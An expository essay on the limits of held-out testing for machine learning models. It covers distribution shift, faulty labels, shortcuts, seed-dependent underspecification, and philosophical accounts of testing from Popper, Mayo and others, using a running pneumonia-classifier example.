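Google Flu Trends estimated flu activity in the United States from how often people searched for certain terms. As Keevers recounts, it closely reproduced the official figures in 2007, then got both the timing and the intensity of flu activity wrong between 2009 and 2012. Nobody knows exactly why, but Google kept updating its search engine, and people's habits changed too. Testing on a random sample of searches held back in 2007 couldn't have detected changes that hadn't happened yet.

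Moving a model to another place can also cause distribution shift. *A deep learning approach for predicting severity of COVID-19 patients* describes a model trained on data from three hospital systems. Its AUC for predicting death was 0.85. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At Mount Sinai Hospital, which had no part in the main training, the AUC was 0.74. The researchers attribute the drop to missing data, because the Mount Sinai records had no white blood cell counts. Doctors there would have received worse predictions even if their patients were similar to those in the training data.

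Falls of this size are common. *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, a review of models for intensive care, reports that AUC often dropped by nearly 0.05 to 0.1 on outside data, and that only a third of the studies had tested their models on such data. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, which combines results across studies, found milder drops than its authors expected from earlier work, but it warns that AUC can hide serious failures. In a 2019 competition to predict sepsis, AUC fell only mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, the predictions there scored worse than making none.

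AUC can fail to reveal such failures because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose the developer tests the pneumonia classifier on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. The classifier detects 40 of them and raises 40 false alarms among the other 950, so its error rate is 5% and half its alarms are correct. A walk-in clinic then adopts it, but only 10 in every 1,000 patients there have pneumonia. If the classifier detects the same share of cases and raises false alarms at the same rate, it will detect 8 of the 10 and raise about 42 false alarms. Its AUC is unchanged and its error rate falls to 4.4%, but only about one in six alarms is correct.

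*External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity* reports that models for appendicitis in children performed worse at a second hospital, and gives a shift in prevalence as one reason. Retraining showed promise as a remedy, though the researchers say its limits need more study.

### Wrong and contested labels

A held-out score counts disagreements with the labels, and some of those may be the labels' fault. Suppose there are two classes, the model's true error rate is R, and a fraction η of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's mistakes. The model then disagrees with a label when exactly one of them is wrong:

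measured error = R(1 − η) + (1 − R)η

If 3% of the X-ray labels are wrong at random and the measured error is 5%, the classifier's true error is only about 2.1%. But if the radiologists tended to overlook faint pneumonias, the classifier may have learned to overlook them too. The test would then count those misses as correct, and the true error would be higher than the measured one. The developer can't tell from the score alone which of these has happened.

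Careful reviewers can miss many faulty labels. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts reviewed every candidate task to remove unfair ones. For the later audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that a strong model had not solved consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The tests served as labels, and some required the fix to be written in a particular way. One imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the task description. Others checked for features that were not in the description.

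The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that relied only on the descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%. Contamination is especially helpful on these tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's later release notes.

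Mistakes in an answer key can also lower a correct model's score, by 2 percentage points each on a 50-question test. When a model gets nearly everything else right, a disagreement with the key is a reason to check both the model's answer and the key.

Sometimes experts can't settle what the right label is. Keevers gives the example of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which doctors once treated as separate conditions but now regard as parts of a spectrum. A program that sorted patients into the two classes would have scored well under the old definitions and badly under the new ones. Keevers suggests treating test accuracy in such cases as a check of consistency, not correctness.

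### Cues that work only in the data

A model can also get the right answers by relying on a cue that won't hold in use, which researchers call a shortcut. Keevers cites a program that separated online messages about atheism from those about Christianity. It relied on the word "Posting", which happened to be frequent in the headers of the Christianity messages. The program scored high because the training and test data shared this quirk.

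Some shortcuts are so informative that the most accurate model on held-out data has to use them. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) discusses a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink with which doctors had marked suspicious spots. The ink improved the predictions, perhaps because the doctors knew things that the photograph didn't show. Suppose ink appears on 90% of the cancers and 10% of the harmless spots. A classifier that looks only for ink would be right 90% of the time. But if a clinic ran it before any doctor had examined the patient, it would find no ink and miss every cancer.

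D'Amour and colleagues found a subtler shortcut in a model that predicts acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients. Hospital staff usually take blood in the morning but order extra tests at other hours for patients who need close watching, so the time of a test partly reflects how worried the staff are. The researchers moved each patient's records to a different time of day and removed the blood tests that weren't directly relevant to the diagnosis. The model's performance fell, even though the remaining test results were the same. In a preliminary experiment, a model that never received the time of day did equally well on ordinary held-out data, so the shortcut seems to have been unnecessary.

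### The same score from different models

In the kidney experiment, models with similar held-out scores also relied on the timing of tests to very different degrees. Two of them differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. These models may still behave differently on other data.

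Their simplest example is an epidemic model in which the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious are unknown. Early on, nearly everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, but so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. Held-out case counts from the same early weeks can't distinguish the two. Yet the model predicts that about 30% of the population would be infected at the peak in the 10-day version and less than 5% in the 2-day version.

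D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. On the ordinary held-out images, the copies' accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. The researchers then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to check for a particular behaviour. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. The ordinary scores gave little indication of which copies would perform best on the stress tests. The size of the effect depended on the test. When the images were only brightened, the standard deviation was 0.3 points.

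D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a classifier for diabetic eye disease, differing only in the starting values for the last stage of training. The versions' AUCs varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of those images could not easily explain the difference. Two versions gave similarly reliable risk estimates for the four familiar camera types but clearly different ones for the fifth. The evidence was weaker for a skin classifier. Its accuracy varied between versions for several skin types, but the variation was unlikely to be due to chance for only one of them, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

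The researchers found the same pattern in language models. They trained BERT, an early language model, from five random seeds, then adapted each of the five to specific tasks with 20 more seeds, making 100 models per task. On the task of identifying whom a pronoun refers to, all 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. A stress test then measured how strongly each model's gendered links between pronouns and occupations correlated with the real share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and a model's accuracy barely predicted where in that range it fell.

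Later work has confirmed the problem in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech model to 460 hours of recordings six times, each with a different random seed. The six error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out speech from the same collection, but by up to 8.57 points on speech from another collection. The seed with the best score on the first collection had the worst on the second. For the group of speakers with the highest error rates, results differed between seeds by up to 4.68 points, while the usual confidence interval from a single run was only 1.76 points wide. More, and more varied, training data reduced the seed's effect on the gaps between groups but didn't remove it.

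Larger models may be more stable across random seeds. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions grew more alike again, but the smaller models' never did. Even so, predictions of rare words were less stable than those of common ones. The study included no stress tests, so it doesn't show whether larger models would also fail in the same way.

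These gaps of several points between seeds can be true alongside Recht and colleagues' finding that accuracy on new images rises in a straight line with accuracy on the old ones. Their line compares designs from a whole decade, whose accuracies differ by many points. It predicts that copies that differ by 0.1 points on the old images should differ by about 0.1 points on the new ones, so it can't explain the much larger gaps between seeds.

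Accuracy after a shift in the data also doesn't always rise in a straight line with held-out accuracy. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that the relationship bends into a moon shape when the data contain a misleading cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that it can reverse. In that study, researchers coloured images of handwritten digits so that colour was a better guide to the label in training than in later use. When they also mislabelled enough of the training images, the models with the best held-out accuracy did worst after the shift. Stopping training before a model had fitted all the wrong labels prevented the reversal.

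### What better held-out data can repair

Ordinary scoring on better-chosen data revealed many of these failures. Researchers tested the COVID-19 model by calculating its AUC on another hospital's records, without searching for patients it would get wrong. The fifth type of camera and the second speech collection were also held-out data from a different source. Keevers still considers cross-validation a powerful tool, and thinks it works well for games such as chess and go, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning. For less tidy problems, Keevers recommends splits that follow the structure of the data, and monitoring after the model goes into use.

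Each kind of split guards against a particular fault. Splitting by patient prevents the classifier from scoring well by recognising people. Testing on later data shows whether a model still performs well after the changes so far. *From microbial dynamics to risk prediction* describes a model of hospital infections that researchers trained on data from 2018 and 2019 and tested on data from 2020 to 2025. The model's AUC stayed at about 0.71 despite the pandemic.

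External validation, which tests a model on data from another institution, can stop people from using a bad one. *Implementation of the COVID-19 Vulnerability Index Across an International Network* tested a model on data from adults of all ages who had COVID-19, although the model was built for people aged 65 and over. The researchers found its predictions unreliable and recommended against using it during the pandemic.

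Testing a model at one outside hospital samples only one hospital, however many patients it has. *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records* reports on models from two Boston hospitals. The model trained at Beth Israel Deaconess did about as well at Massachusetts General as cross-validation had suggested, but training at Massachusetts General and testing at Beth Israel gave significantly worse results. A developer who had tried only the first direction would have been too optimistic about moving models between hospitals.

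A test result also applies only to the model tested. D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, not the design or training method behind it. If a developer retrains the pneumonia classifier on the outside hospital's images, the new version needs a new test, and those images can no longer serve as outside data.

Other faults can go undetected however the data is split. If radiologists everywhere overlook the same faint pneumonias, an outside hospital's labels will contain the same errors as the developer's. If doctors everywhere mark suspicious spots with ink, a model that relies on the ink will also score well on images from ten more clinics. Testing on later data can't cover changes that happen after the test. If benchmark questions leaked into a language model's training data, dividing them differently won't fix the problem, and only new questions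 will help.

Splitting by group also requires the developer to know which groups matter. A developer who suspected the portable scanner could hold back all its images and find the pneumonia classifier's flaw at once, but one who didn't would have no reason to. Another hospital's data might include hardly any images from portable scanners. Deliberate interference is even harder to sample. Keevers cites an experiment in which a few pieces of white tape made image recognition software read a stop sign as a speed limit. A random sample of road signs would include such a sign only if someone had already altered signs in this way.

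## Does validating a model resemble testing a scientific theory?

Scientific theories and data-driven models both produce predictions about unexamined cases, and both can be wrong. A theory can pass many tests and still be false, much as the pneumonia classifier can score 95% and still misread every image from one type of scanner. Philosophers of science have long argued about what a passed or failed test shows about a theory, and some of their answers carry over to models.

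### Popper's asymmetry

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that scientists can refute a general theory but never verify it, just as one white raven disproves the claim that all ravens are black but no number of black ravens can prove it. He thought science differed from other claims to knowledge in its readiness to risk refutation. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) recounts his favourite example. Albert Einstein's theory of general relativity predicted that starlight passing the sun would bend by a definite amount, and Einstein was prepared to abandon the theory if careful observers found otherwise. For Popper, finding the predicted amount of bending showed only that the theory had survived a test that could have refuted it, not that the theory had become more probable.

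Popper did not think one odd observation was enough to refute a theory, because an instrument might have malfunctioned. He asked for a reproducible effect, but *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks* (Buchholz and Raidl, 2022) notes that he never said exactly what would count as one.

Held-out testing is somewhat like this, because the classifier might get any of the test images wrong. Withholding the test set until the classifier is finished serves the same purpose as making a prediction before the eclipse. A classifier that has memorised its training images resembles a theory adjusted to fit facts that were already known.

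### What a failed prediction refutes

Scientists can't derive a prediction from a theory alone. To predict where a star will appear in a telescope, an astronomer also needs a theory of optics and has to assume that the telescope works. These extra premises are called auxiliary hypotheses. If the prediction fails, at least one premise must be false, but the failure doesn't show which one, so a determined defender of the theory can always blame an auxiliary hypothesis. This is called the Duhem-Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine.

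If the pneumonia classifier outputs "no pneumonia" for an image labelled "pneumonia", the classifier may be wrong. The radiologists may also have misread the image, a clerk may have attached another patient's label to it, or the software that converts the scanner's files may have darkened it. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed that explanations other than model error are sometimes correct.

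Successful tests are ambiguous too. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) points out that two errors can cancel, so that a faulty model gives the right output and nobody notices. This happens, for example, when the radiologists and the classifier miss the same faint pneumonias.

As Buchholz and Raidl explain, the philosopher Imre Lakatos allowed scientists to change an auxiliary hypothesis if the change led to new predictions, but not if it merely explained the failure away. By this standard, a developer who blames the conversion software should predict that correcting it will fix the classifier's answers on other images from that scanner. A developer who blames the labels should predict that a new panel of radiologists, who haven't seen the classifier's answers, will mostly agree with the classifier.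 Both predictions are easy to check. Testers of models have an advantage over many scientists here, because they can run the same classifier on the same image as often as they like and change one thing at a time.

### Rates and universal claims

A single white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black. One misread X-ray doesn't refute the claim that a classifier errs on 5% of patients, because that claim leads us to expect about 50 errors in 1,000 images. Buchholz and Raidl note that Popper's idea doesn't extend directly to probabilistic hypotheses for this reason.

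No test result can logically contradict a claimed error rate, because a classifier with a true error rate of 5% could, with extraordinarily bad luck, get 200 of 1,000 images wrong. Testers therefore need a convention for when to reject a claim. If the true rate is 5%, a test set of 1,000 images will produce 62 or more errors only about one time in twenty. A hospital and a developer might agree to reject the 5% claim if the classifier makes at least 62 errors, which means they would wrongly reject a true claim about that often.

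People also make universal claims about models. A developer might say that slightly brightening an image never changes the classifier's answer. A single image whose answer does change, checked twice, refutes this, just as a white raven refutes the claim that all ravens are black. A hospital might assume that its model gives useful answers on images from every scanner in the building, and a batch of images from one scanner could prove it wrong.

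Other claims concern mechanism, meaning how the model arrives at its answers. The claim that a classifier responds to the lungs, and not to marks that staff put on the image, implies that its answer should stay the same if a tester removes the marks and leaves the lungs unchanged. The error rate on ordinary patients can match the advertised rate even if all of these claims are false. Advertisements usually give only the rate, but a buyer who reads "95% accurate" may well assume that the other claims are also true.

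### Truth or fitness for use

Oreskes and colleagues wrote about computer models of groundwater, minerals and climate, some of which governments were using to judge whether a site could hold nuclear waste. They argue that nobody can verify such a model, because verifying a statement means establishing its truth, which is possible only in a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, where every component is known. A model of a natural system is open because it depends on incomplete measurements and on assumptions that may not hold.

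Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a person who promises to stay home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but the person is out because their mother has died. The promise was sincere but didn't account for something nobody foresaw. On another day, a visitor finds the person at home revising and wrongly concludes that it must be raining. Logicians call the visitor's mistake affirming the consequent. A modeller makes the same mistake by reasoning that because a correct model would match the data, a model that matches the data must be correct. Other models might match equally well, as the two versions of the epidemic model did with early case counts. Observations can still partly confirm a model, and Oreskes and colleagues accept that many varied matches make a serious flaw less likely.

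They also criticise a practice that closely resembles held-out testing. Some hydrologists divided their data in two, tuned the model on the first part and "verified" it on the second. The model usually did badly on the second part, so the hydrologists tuned it again, which turned the second part into more tuning data. A developer who uses the test set only once avoids this problem, but still can't be sure that the future will resemble the data, because small errors can grow over long periods and natural systems change.

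Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, accepts the logic but rejects the conclusion that validation is impossible. For Rykiel, validating a model means showing that it meets a stated performance standard under stated conditions for a stated use. The modeller has to specify all three before testing, and the most common fault in ecology is never stating the standard. If the conditions change, the model needs validating again, but a failure under the new conditions doesn't cancel the earlier result. The ecologist Hal Caswell had already concluded that a model can be validated as a predictor and refuted as a theory at the same time.

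Rykiel disagrees with Oreskes and colleagues less than it seems. Rykiel cites them for the point that matching the data can't establish a model's scientific content, and they object mainly to what the word "validated" suggests to the public. A hospital needs Rykiel's kind of validation, which tests a claim that can fail, such as "The classifier misses at most 10% of pneumonias in adults scanned on these four machines." The warning from Oreskes and colleagues applies when someone shortens that claim to "clinically validated" in a brochure.

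### What physicists ask for

Ptolemy's ancient Earth-centred system illustrates Caswell's point. Hogg and Villar (2024), in *Is machine learning good or bad for the natural sciences?*, say that it predicted new planetary positions as accurately as Johannes Kepler's ellipses did. The two would therefore have scored equally well on held-out data. Astronomers preferred Kepler's system because it fitted other ideas of the time, above all that the planets go round the sun, and later because it fitted Isaac Newton's theory of gravity.

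Hogg and Villar argue that the only standard in machine learning is performance on held-out data, whereas physicists also expect a theory to explain several different kinds of data and to connect with well-confirmed principles such as the conservation laws. Edwin Hubble and Milton Humason's discovery that the universe is expanding mattered because of what it revealed about the age and history of the universe. It also made it possible to predict the redshifts of further galaxies, but a neural network that made the same predictions would not have been an important discovery.

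Adversarial examples show the difference. According to Hogg and Villar, these examples show dramatically that models don't work the way people naively suppose, yet most practitioners don't conclude that the method is wrong. A typical response is to add altered examples to the training data. Hogg (2022), in the blog post *epistemology and adversarial attacks*, argues much more strongly that in many scientific uses a successful attack completely invalidates the method, because it shows that the model isn't doing what the scientists expected.

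This is persuasive when the scientific conclusion depends on the mechanism. Suppose an astronomer uses a network to estimate galaxy masses from images, then uses those estimates to argue about how galaxies form. If altering a few faint pixels doubles an estimate, something other than the galaxy is influencing it, which casts doubt on the argument even if the average error on held-out galaxies is small.

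The argument is much less persuasive when people need only an error rate. Hogg and Villar describe classifiers in particle detectors that decide, in a tiny fraction of a second, which collisions to record. Physicists can measure how often such a classifier discards an event that a slower calculation would keep, and an input that no collision could produce doesn't change that rate. The pneumonia classifier is more like these classifiers as long as staff use it only to decide whose scan a radiologist reads first. Hogg's standard would apply if a researcher used its internal workings to argue that some shadow on the lung is an early sign of pneumonia.

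Even a rate must be interpreted carefully when the reference data come from a model. The data-driven model of the Humboldt Glacier learned from a physics simulation. Held-out runs of that simulation can show how closely the model copies it, but they contain any mistakes the simulation makes about the ice. Hogg and Villar warn that replacing simulations with such copies strengthens confirmation bias.

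### Waiting for failures and looking for them

Corfield and colleagues compare Popper's ideas with statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a model fitted to a sample will perform on new cases. Both need a way to measure how wide a range of data a class of hypotheses can fit. If the class contains a hypothesis to fit every possible data set, finding one that fits the observed data is no achievement.

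Popper's measure, the dimension of a theory, is the number d such that no d observations can refute the theory but some set of d + 1 can. Learning theory uses the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class of models, which is the largest number of points that can be arranged so that, for every way of assigning two labels to them, some model in the class separates the two labels.

The theory that a straight line can separate points marked "+" on a sheet of paper from those marked "−" has a Popper dimension of 2 and a VC dimension of 3. The Popper dimension is 2 because a line can separate any two points, but no line can separate three points in a row marked "+", "−", "+". The VC dimension is 3 because a line can separate three points in a triangle however they are marked, but no arrangement of four points has this property. The difference grows with the number of measurements per case.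 For flat boundaries in a space of n dimensions, the VC dimension is n + 1, while the Popper dimension is still 2.

Corfield and colleagues illustrate the difference with the claim that a flat boundary separates women from men by weight, height and waist size. Suppose a researcher has measured a woman of 60 kg and 160 cm with an 80 cm waist, and a man of 70 kg and 170 cm with a 90 cm waist. A follower of Popper would look for a woman of 80 kg and 180 cm with a 100 cm waist. The man's measurements lie halfway between the two women's, so no flat boundary could put both women on one side and the man on the other.

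A learning theorist would draw people at random, and they would almost never line up so exactly. If a boundary fits a large random sample well, the low VC dimension supports a guarantee that it will probably be accurate on other people drawn the same way.

Corfield and colleagues acknowledge that Popper may simply have made a mistake in the definition, but they also suggest that he was describing a different activity. Seldin and Schölkopf, in *On the Relations and Differences between Popper Dimension, Exclusion Dimension and VC-Dimension*, likewise suggest that falsification is active, while in the usual kind of machine learning a learner passively receives examples from a fixed source. Targeted probing differs from held-out testing in the same way.

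Learning theory and Popper's account of science each leave something out. Corfield and colleagues observe that Popper's main book never explains how far anyone can rely on a well-tested theory, although everyone relies on astronomers' predictions of the next eclipse. Learning theory can provide a statement about a theory's probable accuracy without implying that the theory is probably true. But its guarantee covers only further cases from the same source, and the 180 cm tall woman may be rare there.

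The VC dimension is of little practical help with neural networks. Popper connected ease of refutation with having few adjustable parameters. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give the counterexample of a family of wave-shaped classifiers that has only one parameter, the frequency, but an infinite VC dimension. Buchholz and Raidl explain that neural networks have such high capacity that classical theory predicts a risk of severe overfitting, yet they often do well on new cases. This difficulty doesn't affect the margin of error of a held-out score.

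### Falsification during training

Buchholz and Raidl locate falsification in neural network training. At each step, the training program replaces the network's parameters with ones that fit the training data better, which they describe as one hypothesis refuting another. Because the program measures fit as an average over many examples, a single faulty example can't refute a hypothesis, which makes Popper's "reproducible effect" more precise. The network's basic design stays fixed during training, as a telescope's optics do during an observation. Training also tends to end with small parameter values, which they compare to Popper's preference for simple hypotheses.

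The comparison with scientific testing is loose. The stochastic gradient method usually estimates the loss from a small batch of examples and updates the model without checking whether the loss on the whole training set has fallen, so it sometimes replaces a better hypothesis with a worse one. Buchholz and Raidl acknowledge that training reuses a fixed set of data, whereas scientists design new experiments. Their account also describes how a model is produced and does not settle what a tester can learn about the finished model.

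Their proposal for improving training is closer to Popper. They suggest continually giving the algorithm new data, chosen because they are likely to cause it problems. They also draw on Lakatos's maxim that "there is no falsification before the emergence of a better theory". This describes public benchmarks well, because researchers usually keep a model despite its errors until another model makes fewer.

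### Severity and the X-ray test

The philosopher Deborah Mayo's account of testing applies to claims about rates as well as universal claims. Rubin (2025) explains in *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity in Popper's Philosophy* that, on this account, a claim passes a severe test if it passes and would very probably have failed, or done less well, if it were false.

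For the pneumonia classifier, take the claim that the true error rate is below some value r. The test produced 50 errors in 1,000. The severity with which the claim passed is the probability of a worse result if the claim were only just false:

severity of "R(f) < r" = P(more than 50 errors, if R(f) = r)

| Claim about the true error rate | Severity, given 50 errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Below 7% | about 99% |
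| Below 6% | about 90% |
| Below 5% | about 46% |

The same 50 errors strongly support the first claim and barely support the last. The psychologist Brian Haig, in Gelman, Haig and colleagues (2019), *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"*, sees this distinction as an advantage over reporting one confidence interval, which treats all the values inside it alike.

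Now take the claim that no type of scanner makes the classifier's answers worthless. It is false because of the portable scanner that supplies 0.1% of images. The probability that the test set contains no such image is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If it contains one, the extra mistake raises the error rate by a tenth of a point, too little to notice. A careful developer might sort the errors by scanner, but would probably want at least three from the same machine before suspecting a pattern. The chance of getting three or more such images is only about 8%, so even this inspection would usually fail to expose the false claim.

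The radiographer who collects 50 images from each type of scanner tests the same claim very severely. If the classifier fails completely on any of those types, the radiographer will almost certainly see it. The same images are a poor test of the 5% error rate. Severity depends on both the test and the claim, so saying that a developer tested a model severely means little without naming the claim the test could have refuted.

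### Popper's severity and Mayo's

Popper had a different definition. For a hypothesis h, evidence e and background knowledge b,

severity = p(e | h and b) / p(e | b)

If a result has a 1% chance given background knowledge alone but is nearly certain under the hypothesis, the test's severity is about 100. Rubin explains that Popper also wanted crucial tests, in which the hypothesis and an accepted rival predict different results.

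Crucial tests are especially useful for finding shortcuts. In a clinic where doctors mark suspicious spots with ink, a classifier that recognises the cancer and one that recognises the ink would give the same answer for most photographs. Photographs of the same spots without ink can show which of the two a classifier is recognising, while more photographs from that clinic would do little to settle the question. The researchers who moved kidney patients' blood tests to another time of day ran a similar test.

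The two definitions differ on whether unreported searches matter. Suppose a developer scores 1,000 classifiers on the test set and reports only the best. Popper's formula relates the stated hypothesis to the stated evidence, so the hidden search does not change its result. Popper expected rival scientists to expose a biased result through criticism and further tests. Under Mayo's definition, the search matters directly because it makes a good score more likely even if the chosen classifier is mediocre.

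Machine learning gives good reason to prefer Mayo's definition. In the simulation by Dwork and colleagues, selection alone made a worthless classifier look useful. Fresh data would eventually have exposed the error, as Popper would have expected, but a hospital might have bought the classifier before then.

### Objections to Mayo's account

Critics say that Mayo's severe tests support only local claims about particular experiments, and Rubin adds that no single test can refute a universal theory. This limitation matters little to someone validating a model, because a hospital, for example, mostly wants to know how the model performs on its own patients and machines.

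Mayo replies that many local results can together test a larger theory. The philosopher Prasanta Bandyopadhyay and colleagues object that this gets the probabilities backwards. If each of ten independent claims has a 95% probability of being true, the probability that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and every further claim lowers it. Rubin notes that Bandyopadhyay and colleagues treat severity as a matter of likelihoods, which Mayo doesn't. Suppose each of ten tests targets a different weakness and has a 5% chance of missing it when it is present. A classifier with at least one of the weaknesses then has at most a 5% chance of passing all ten, so adding tests doesn't make the combined test less severe. Both calculations are correct, but the first gives the probability that every claim is true, while the second limits the probability that a flawed classifier passes every test.

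Bayesians, who use probability to measure belief, would object that a hospital wants to know how probable it is that this classifier is sound, and severity doesn't measure that. If nearly every classifier on the market had the scanner flaw, many of those that passed a good test for it might still have it. Haig replies on Mayo's behalf that Bayesian methods don't control how often a test would miss an error, so they can't by themselves show that a test was stringent.

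Calculating severity also requires knowing how the test was carried out. Researchers can publish their plans in advance, but Rubin argues that this doesn't help if they may depart from the plan when the data seem to call for it. Without knowing how often they would do so over many repetitions, nobody can calculate how often the procedure would pass a false claim. The same problem arises when a developer promises a single test but may discard "unusable" images after seeing the results.

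Open-ended claims, such as "The classifier has no serious weakness," are also difficult to assess. The classifier might fail on images from a particular scanner, on a rare disease, on patients with pacemakers or in a way nobody has thought of. The test would detect each of these weaknesses with a different probability, so the claim as a whole has no single severity. Testers can put a number on severity only by specifying the weakness and how bad it would have to be.

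### Validity arguments

Psychologists who design intelligence tests have a related problem, because a score on a set of puzzles doesn't by itself show that somebody would be good at a job. They address it with a validity argument, which Freiesleben and Zezulka adapt to machine learning. The tester states the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions needed to infer it from the score, collects evidence for and against each assumption, and narrows the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

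They break long arguments into five kinds of inference. Applied to the pneumonia classifier, these might be as follows.

| Inference | Conclusion about the classifier | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It errs on about 5% of patients like those tested | The statistical conditions for held-out testing hold |
| Extrapolation | It does about as well on other hospitals' data | Performance is stable across populations and informative about other measures |
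| Conceptualisation | It is good at recognising pneumonia | The images, labels and error measure capture that task |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are varied, the data plentiful and the relevant facts recorded |
| Decision | Doctors should use it to choose whom to treat first | The rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and does no wider harm |

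Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the argument to a bridge, which can become useless if one span breaks. The conceptualisation span is weak for ImageNet. Its contest counted an answer as correct if the official label was among the model's five guesses. For a picture labelled "miniature schnauzer", the guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" counted as correct. A model that guessed two other kinds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign was marked wrong, even if the picture showed a dog in a street.

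The Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest to predict how the lives of 15-year-olds had turned out, shows how much we have to assume before concluding that something can't be predicted. The data came from interviews with more than 4,200 families over 15 years, and researchers submitted 160 models. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for a layoff. These low scores could mean that life outcomes are unpredictable, that there were too few families, or that the interviewers didn't ask about what mattered. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, which is another example of the Duhem-Quine problem.

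Writing the assumptions down makes evasion harder, though it doesn't solve that problem. A developer who stated before the test that the labels are reliable can't blame them for a failed result without giving up part of the argument for the classifier.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, explicitly bases a test on the ideas of Popper and Mayo. The test addresses one way the conceptualisation step can fail, when a model predicts something other than what its users intended. For example, a program meant to predict success at law school might mostly predict applicants' race. Psychologists say a measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't capture things it isn't supposed to measure.

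The tester chooses one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades and passing the bar exam, and an unacceptable one, such as race. Using separate data, the tester converts the model's score into a probability for each outcome. For each applicant in the test set, the tester calculates how wrong each probability was and ranks the outcomes from best to worst predicted. The model passes if the unacceptable outcome ranks worse than chance could easily explain if the outcomes were interchangeable.

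Coston takes failure as the starting assumption, so a model passes only if there is enough evidence against that assumption. The procedure aims to limit the chance of passing a bad model to 5%. It doesn't limit the chance of failing a good one, so a failure is inconclusive and may mean only that there was too little data.

Coston applied the test to a model that predicts first-year law school grades from admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender, which was the worst predicted of four outcomes for 45.7% of applicants, but failed for race (coded as white or non-white), which was the best predicted for 91%. A version trained to hide race also failed, although its scores correlated less with race than with any of the acceptable outcomes.

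The second failure is weaker evidence than it appears, because 93% of the applicants were white. A score with no connection to race would give every applicant a 93% probability of being white. For a white applicant the loss would be −ln 0.93, or about 0.07, compared with about 0.69 for an outcome as uncertain as a coin toss, which above-median grades roughly are. Race would rank first or second of the four for 93% of applicants, so its average rank could be at most

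0.93 × 2 + 0.07 × 4 ≈ 2.1

The average would be 2.5 if the outcomes were interchangeable, and a model needs a higher average to pass, so a model that contained no information about race would also fail. Coston converts the scores separately for each outcome to remove the effect of differences in frequency, but the effect remains. It would be fairer to measure how much the score improves on guessing from the frequencies.

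The original model's AUC is better evidence against it, because AUC doesn't depend on how common an outcome is. The AUC was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar exam, and 0.63 for first-year grades, the outcome the model was trained to predict.

A model can also pass the test despite meeting Coston's definition of failure, which is predicting the unacceptable outcome at least as well as any one of the acceptable outcomes. This can happen because the test averages the ranks. If a model always predicted gender better than first-year grades but worse than the other two outcomes, gender would have an average rank of 3 and the model would pass.

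Coston also tested COMPAS, a risk score used in US criminal courts, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. COMPAS clearly failed when the unacceptable outcome was being under 25. It narrowly failed when the unacceptable outcome was race, with a p-value of 0.0255. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the model deserved to fail, and the limit was 0.025 because Coston was testing two hypotheses at once. Passing would still not have shown that COMPAS predicts crime, because police don't detect every offence and are more likely to arrest members of some groups than others for the same behaviour.

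## Why and how are models probed for specific weaknesses?

The simplest argument for targeted probing is that it requires far fewer examples to test a rare weakness. A random sample would need about 50,000 X-rays to include 50 from the portable scanner whose images the pneumonia classifier misclassifies, but a radiographer could collect those 50 directly.

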